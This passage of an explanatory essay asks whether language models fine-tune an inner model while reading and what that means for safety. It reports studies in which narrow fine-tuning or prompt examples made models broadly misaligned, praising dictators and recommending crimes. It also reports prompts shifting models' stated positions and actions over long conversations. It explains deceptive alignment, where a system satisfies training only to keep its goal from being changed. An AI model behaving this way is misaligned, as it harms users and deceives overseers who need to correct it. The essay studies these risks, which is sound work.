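These results are weak evidence about models without such layers, like GPT-2 or Llama. In Qwen3-Next and K3, pretraining only had to find useful keys, values and step sizes for an update rule that was already built in. In an ordinary transformer, it would have to find the rule as well. The results do suggest that learning while reading helps to predict ordinary text, so pretraining would favour such a procedure if it could reach the necessary weights.

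An experiment by Tandon and colleagues suggests that gradient steps provide some benefit beyond that of ordinary attention. They trained 760-million-parameter models on texts of 8,000 tokens, short enough for attention to cover the whole text. Without updates, the standard transformer had a loss of 2.827 and their modified architecture had a loss of 2.825. With updates after every 1,000 tokens, the modified architecture's loss fell to 2.805, which lowered its perplexity from 16.9 to 16.5.

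## What would internal fine-tuning imply for capabilities and safety?

The designers of Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 know which parts of those models learn during reading, because they put them there. If an ordinary transformer had acquired internal fine-tuning in pretraining, its developers might not know. Panigrahi and colleagues write that a large model's ability to train an auxiliary model on its input, which could be any text at all, "feels worrisome" from the perspective of AI safety. They leave the argument mostly implicit, but it seems to have four premises:

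1. The model trains an inner model on its input, and the inner model affects the output.
2. The more text the model reads, the further this training can take the inner model from its starting point.
3. Tests before release cover only a small part of the long texts that the model will read in use.
4. The inner model's behaviour before the training is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

If all four hold, a model could pass its tests and still show new abilities or behaviour after a long conversation or after reading a large set of documents.

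Whether the second premise holds depends on the design. A longer text gives Kimi K3's delta-rule layers more updates, but it gives TinT only more data for each of its few steps.

The argument also works without internal fine-tuning. If we weaken premise 1 to "the model learns from its input", the rest needs little change beyond replacing "the inner model" with "the model". Internal fine-tuning therefore adds to the worry only if it lets a prompt change a model more than other kinds of in-context learning do, or less predictably.

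### The safety remarks in the TinT paper

Panigrahi and colleagues describe a worst case in which users supply harmful text, the model implicitly fine-tunes on it, and its output becomes even more harmful. They add in their impact statement that although users cannot modify a deployed model directly, the model might update itself as it reads and behave in ways nobody has seen before. They think it would be hard to restrict such a model.

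The same statement begins by saying that the construction "does not appear to increase the probability of harmful behavior", because people have long been able to tune a model in this way and TinT doesn't make the tuning more expressive. It also describes a possible benefit, which is that developers could pretrain models with fine-tuning machinery built in, and these might learn to detect malicious content without a separate filter.

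The worry and the reassurance are compatible because they concern different models. Anyone who wants a harmful version of GPT-2 can fine-tune it with ordinary software, so a simulator ten times as large gives them no advantage. The worry is about models that a company offers only through an interface. The company can refuse to fine-tune them on harmful data, but refusing protects less if a prompt has the same effect. Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments don't address either point.

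### Can a prompt do what fine-tuning does?

Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, offers a proof that it can, under three assumptions. The original model has unlimited context and computing power, transformers with such resources can run any algorithm, and the user has the data used for fine-tuning. For any fine-tuned model and any tolerance ε, there is then a prompting technique T and a number of examples N such that

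TV(P_base(y | x, T), P_fine(y | x)) ≤ ε

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of answers. The technique is to list the N examples before the question x. For typical tasks, the error shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

The proof has a gap where it applies the second assumption. If transformers can run any algorithm, then suitable weights exist for each one. But the original model's weights are already fixed, and nothing in the assumptions rules out weights that make its output independent of the prompt. In the terms used earlier, Sharma treats an existence claim as a presence claim. The more detailed theorems make the problem partly explicit. They bound the error by ε + η, where η is the error of in-context learning itself, and assume that η is small. Whether η is small in real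 models is an empirical question.

The number of examples can also be impractical. For outputs of l tokens from a vocabulary of V, Sharma's bound for limited contexts is proportional to

(l · log V / ε²) · log(1/δ)

where δ is the probability of failure. With 100-token outputs, a vocabulary of 100,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 345,000 examples, or more than 34 million tokens, if the unstated constant is 1. Sharma cites a context window of one million. (The proof's previous line has log(V^l/δ) as its last factor, which would make the number nearly 400 times as large.) Such bounds give an amount that is enough, and a real task may need far less.

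*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) gives a clearer account of what fine-tuning could add. It measures how many bits a model saves on new questions after receiving data, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. On average, the saving is the information the model has kept about the question, plus a general correction to its expectations, minus a "decoding loss" for whatever it fails to use. A transformer keeps everything that fits in its context window, so fine-tuning on the same data can't store more about the question. It can only help the model use the data better. Its advantage therefore can't exceed the decoding loss, which is smaller for models that make better use of their prompts. For GPT-2, that loss was at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token.

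### What generalises better

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two ways of learning with invented facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have known. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned the model on a dataset, generally for 200 to 1,000 steps, or put the dataset in its prompt. They then asked questions that required some inference:

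| Dataset | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples | Name a person from a description that always came after the name | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 facts, each repeated 10 times | Reverse "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples | Combine two statements | Context much better |
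| Invented categories | 2,200 documents about 110 categories | Reversals, deductions, and categories with only one known fact | Context moderately better, but hardly at all on the last test |

The near-zero score exaggerates the failure. The test offered four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it always preferred names that had been answers during training, regardless of the description. Fine-tuning did score above chance on reversals in the invented categories, where other facts supported the same conclusion.

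In-context learning had weaknesses too. Its accuracy on the celebrities fell considerably when nonsense words replaced their names, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B handled syllogisms worse in context than after fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure for transforming mathematical formulas. The prompted model did better than the fine-tuned one when given few examples, but more examples hardly helped it, while the fine-tuned model kept improving.

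The best results often came from combining in-context learning with fine-tuning. The researchers had a model read the data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Although the inferences were already implicit in the data, the model evidently did not learn them through fine-tuning unless they were written out.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern when they tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 1,024 strings of symbols generated from artificial grammars and checked whether it gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. To keep the comparison fair, they used the best number of training passes for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions for the prompt. Fine-tuning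 generally did better on new strings from the same grammar. On other grammars the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the grammar was close to the original. In-context learning varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used.

The two studies used different models and methods, and they also tested different kinds of learning. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested whether a model can draw conclusions from stated facts, which is easier when the text is in the model's context. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether it can extract a statistical pattern from many strings, which gradient descent does well.

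When TinT trains on each example separately, it answers from the updated weights, without access to the examples. If it learned about the celebrities this way, it would probably fail the same reversals as the fine-tuned Gemini. Internal fine-tuning is therefore not simply a stronger form of in-context learning. It would be most likely to add new abilities when a prompt contains many examples of an unfamiliar pattern, and least likely when the model only has to combine a few facts.

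### Narrow examples and broad changes

Fine-tuning can change much more than the behaviour it targets. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

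In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned. They gave three leading models 64 examples of one narrow kind of bad answer, then asked about unrelated topics. Across three such datasets, between 2% and 17% of the responses were broadly misaligned, and with 256 examples the rate reached as high as 58%. When the models were told to reason step by step, about two thirds of the misaligned responses contained reasoning that justified the answer by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona.

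The examples need not be harmful. Fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about a historical figure, without naming the figure, can make it answer unrelated ethical questions as that person might. The LessWrong post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes a similar effect from prompts alone. The effect did not occur when the prompts used three datasets from the original fine-tuning study, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, so prompting doesn't reliably reproduce the effects of fine-tuning.

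Ordinary use can also shift a model's answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to do, and asked again. In one condition, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for several rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by political authors and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. To measure actions as well as opinions, the researchers also gave the models tasks in which each choice implied a position. These are the percentages of cases in which the position changed:

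| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, actions | Reading, stated | Reading, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

The smaller figures may partly reflect chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5's shift of 54.7%, or the 72.7% that Geng and colleagues measured when another model tried to persuade it with factual information.

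They also varied the length of the context, which is relevant to the second premise. During ten rounds of persuasion, the models' stated opinions changed early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. When models read two conservative books, the shift grew as the text increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two progressive books, any shift usually came early. More text therefore doesn't always produce more change, but a test that stops after two rounds can miss later changes in the model's actions.

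### Broad changes without internal training

These experiments matter for safety whether or not internal training explains them. A prompt can change a deployed model's behaviour well beyond the prompt's subject, and restricting who may fine-tune the model doesn't prevent this. But the experiments measured only behaviour, and an explanation without internal training fits the results well.

The model may already contain the misaligned persona before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions in the model's activations that was present before any fine-tuning and common to four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.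 Narrow training can evidently strengthen a bad persona from pretraining instead of building a new one. Examples in a prompt could push the activations the same way. Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which each example raises the odds of a persona until behaviour switches, would then explain how prompting leads to misalignment.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that a model may need to learn very little from the prompt itself. Researchers first fine-tuned models to link two unrelated behaviours. They then wrote system prompts that asked for one behaviour and never mentioned the other. The second behaviour appeared in 45 to 56% of responses, averaged over three wordings, and never in models without the earlier training. The prompts contained no examples to learn from, so they only activated a link that was already in the weights.

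Internal fine-tuning could produce similar behaviour, so these results don't rule it out. To support it, an experiment would have to show a broad change in behaviour that depends on errors on the examples, and trace that change to inner parameters that those errors had altered.

### Mesa-optimizers

A more serious possibility is that a model contains something with aims of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar things for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap's designer searched for a shape that keeps water in a bottle, but the cap isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything itself.

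Hubinger and colleagues call the training process that produces a neural network the base optimizer. If the network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the criterion it uses its mesa-objective. No programmer specifies this criterion. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, since both produce the same behavior in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. Making the mesa-objective match the training objective is called the inner alignment problem. In the extreme case, "deceptive alignment", a system satisfies the training objective only to keep its own objective from being changed.

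*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* describes internal fine-tuning, if GPT did it, as a very clear example of mesa-optimization. One could object that von Oswald and colleagues' layer contains a formula for reducing squared error but no representation of the error as a goal, and would need different weights to reduce anything else. But Hubinger and colleagues call ordinary learning algorithms optimizers because they search for better parameters, and internal gradient descent does this too. What the procedure optimizes matters more than whether it is called mesa-optimization.

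For `1 → 3, 2 → 6`, internal gradient descent would reduce the squared error (w − 3)² + (2w − 6)². This error depends only on w and the examples, not on what the user does with the answer. A system with a goal in the worrying sense would have to compare possible answers by their effects, such as whether they keep the user talking. This would require a model of those effects and a preference among them that persists across prompts. Finding gradient steps in the activations would not establish any of this.

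Testing for an inner learner and testing for a goal also require different experiments. An inner learner should respond to changes in the errors on the examples. To find a goal, researchers would have to block the system's usual route to an outcome and see whether it takes another route to it. Studies of in-context regression could not include this test, because their models have no outcome to pursue beyond the prediction.

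An inner learner without goals could still be harmful. It fits whatever the prompt contains, so if the examples are harmful, a better fit makes the model continue them more faithfully. This is the worst case that Panigrahi and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require anything like deception.

### Does learned optimization make goals more likely?

There is a reasonable case that internal fine-tuning matters for safety. Small transformers trained on regression have learned something close to an optimization algorithm. This considerably weakens one objection to the idea of mesa-optimizers, which was that training would never produce anything so elaborate inside a network.

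Hubinger and colleagues also give a general reason to expect optimization in networks trained on varied tasks. Suppose training can supply P bits of "optimization power", where one bit halves the set of candidate strategies. It can spend them all on N different situations, or spend f(x) of them on building an inner search that contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

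If P is 1,000 bits and an inner search uses 400 of them to add 20 bits in each situation, then with 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search and 80 with it. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without the search and 26 with it. Pretraining text contains far more than 100 kinds of situation. It also comes mostly from people, who pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about others' optimization could reuse that machinery for its own.

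They call the formula a toy model, and other factors favour ready-made rules over search. An inner search, like TinT, may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. Limits on computing time also favour ready-made rules, though less so in models that write out their reasoning or repeat their layers.

Even so, the formula applies equally to searching for the best fit to some examples and searching for the best way to influence a person. It makes inner optimization more plausible without making goals about the world any more likely than other goals. Evidence of internal fine-tuning should therefore somewhat raise our estimate of the more dangerous possibility, mainly by removing a reason to dismiss it. Training that rewards outcomes, such as reinforcement learning, seems a more direct reason for concern, because a preference about outcomes could itself improve the model's score.

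### What depends on the mechanism

Even if no language model has ever trained an inner model, in-context learning gives developers reason to test models on long conversations and large documents, and to measure their actions as well as their stated views. It also gives them reason to address the gap left by restricting access to fine-tuning, since models can still learn from their prompts.

Other implications would hold only if internal fine-tuning took place. Investigators could look for a set of inner parameters that changes as the model reads, and examine it before the model answers. They might block the error signal that drives those changes when the text is harmful, much as Demircan and colleagues switched off a feature in Llama. The size of the auxiliary model and the number of updates would also limit what the model could learn from a long text. Repeating the layers, as GPT-6 Astra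 reportedly does, could raise that limit without adding weights.
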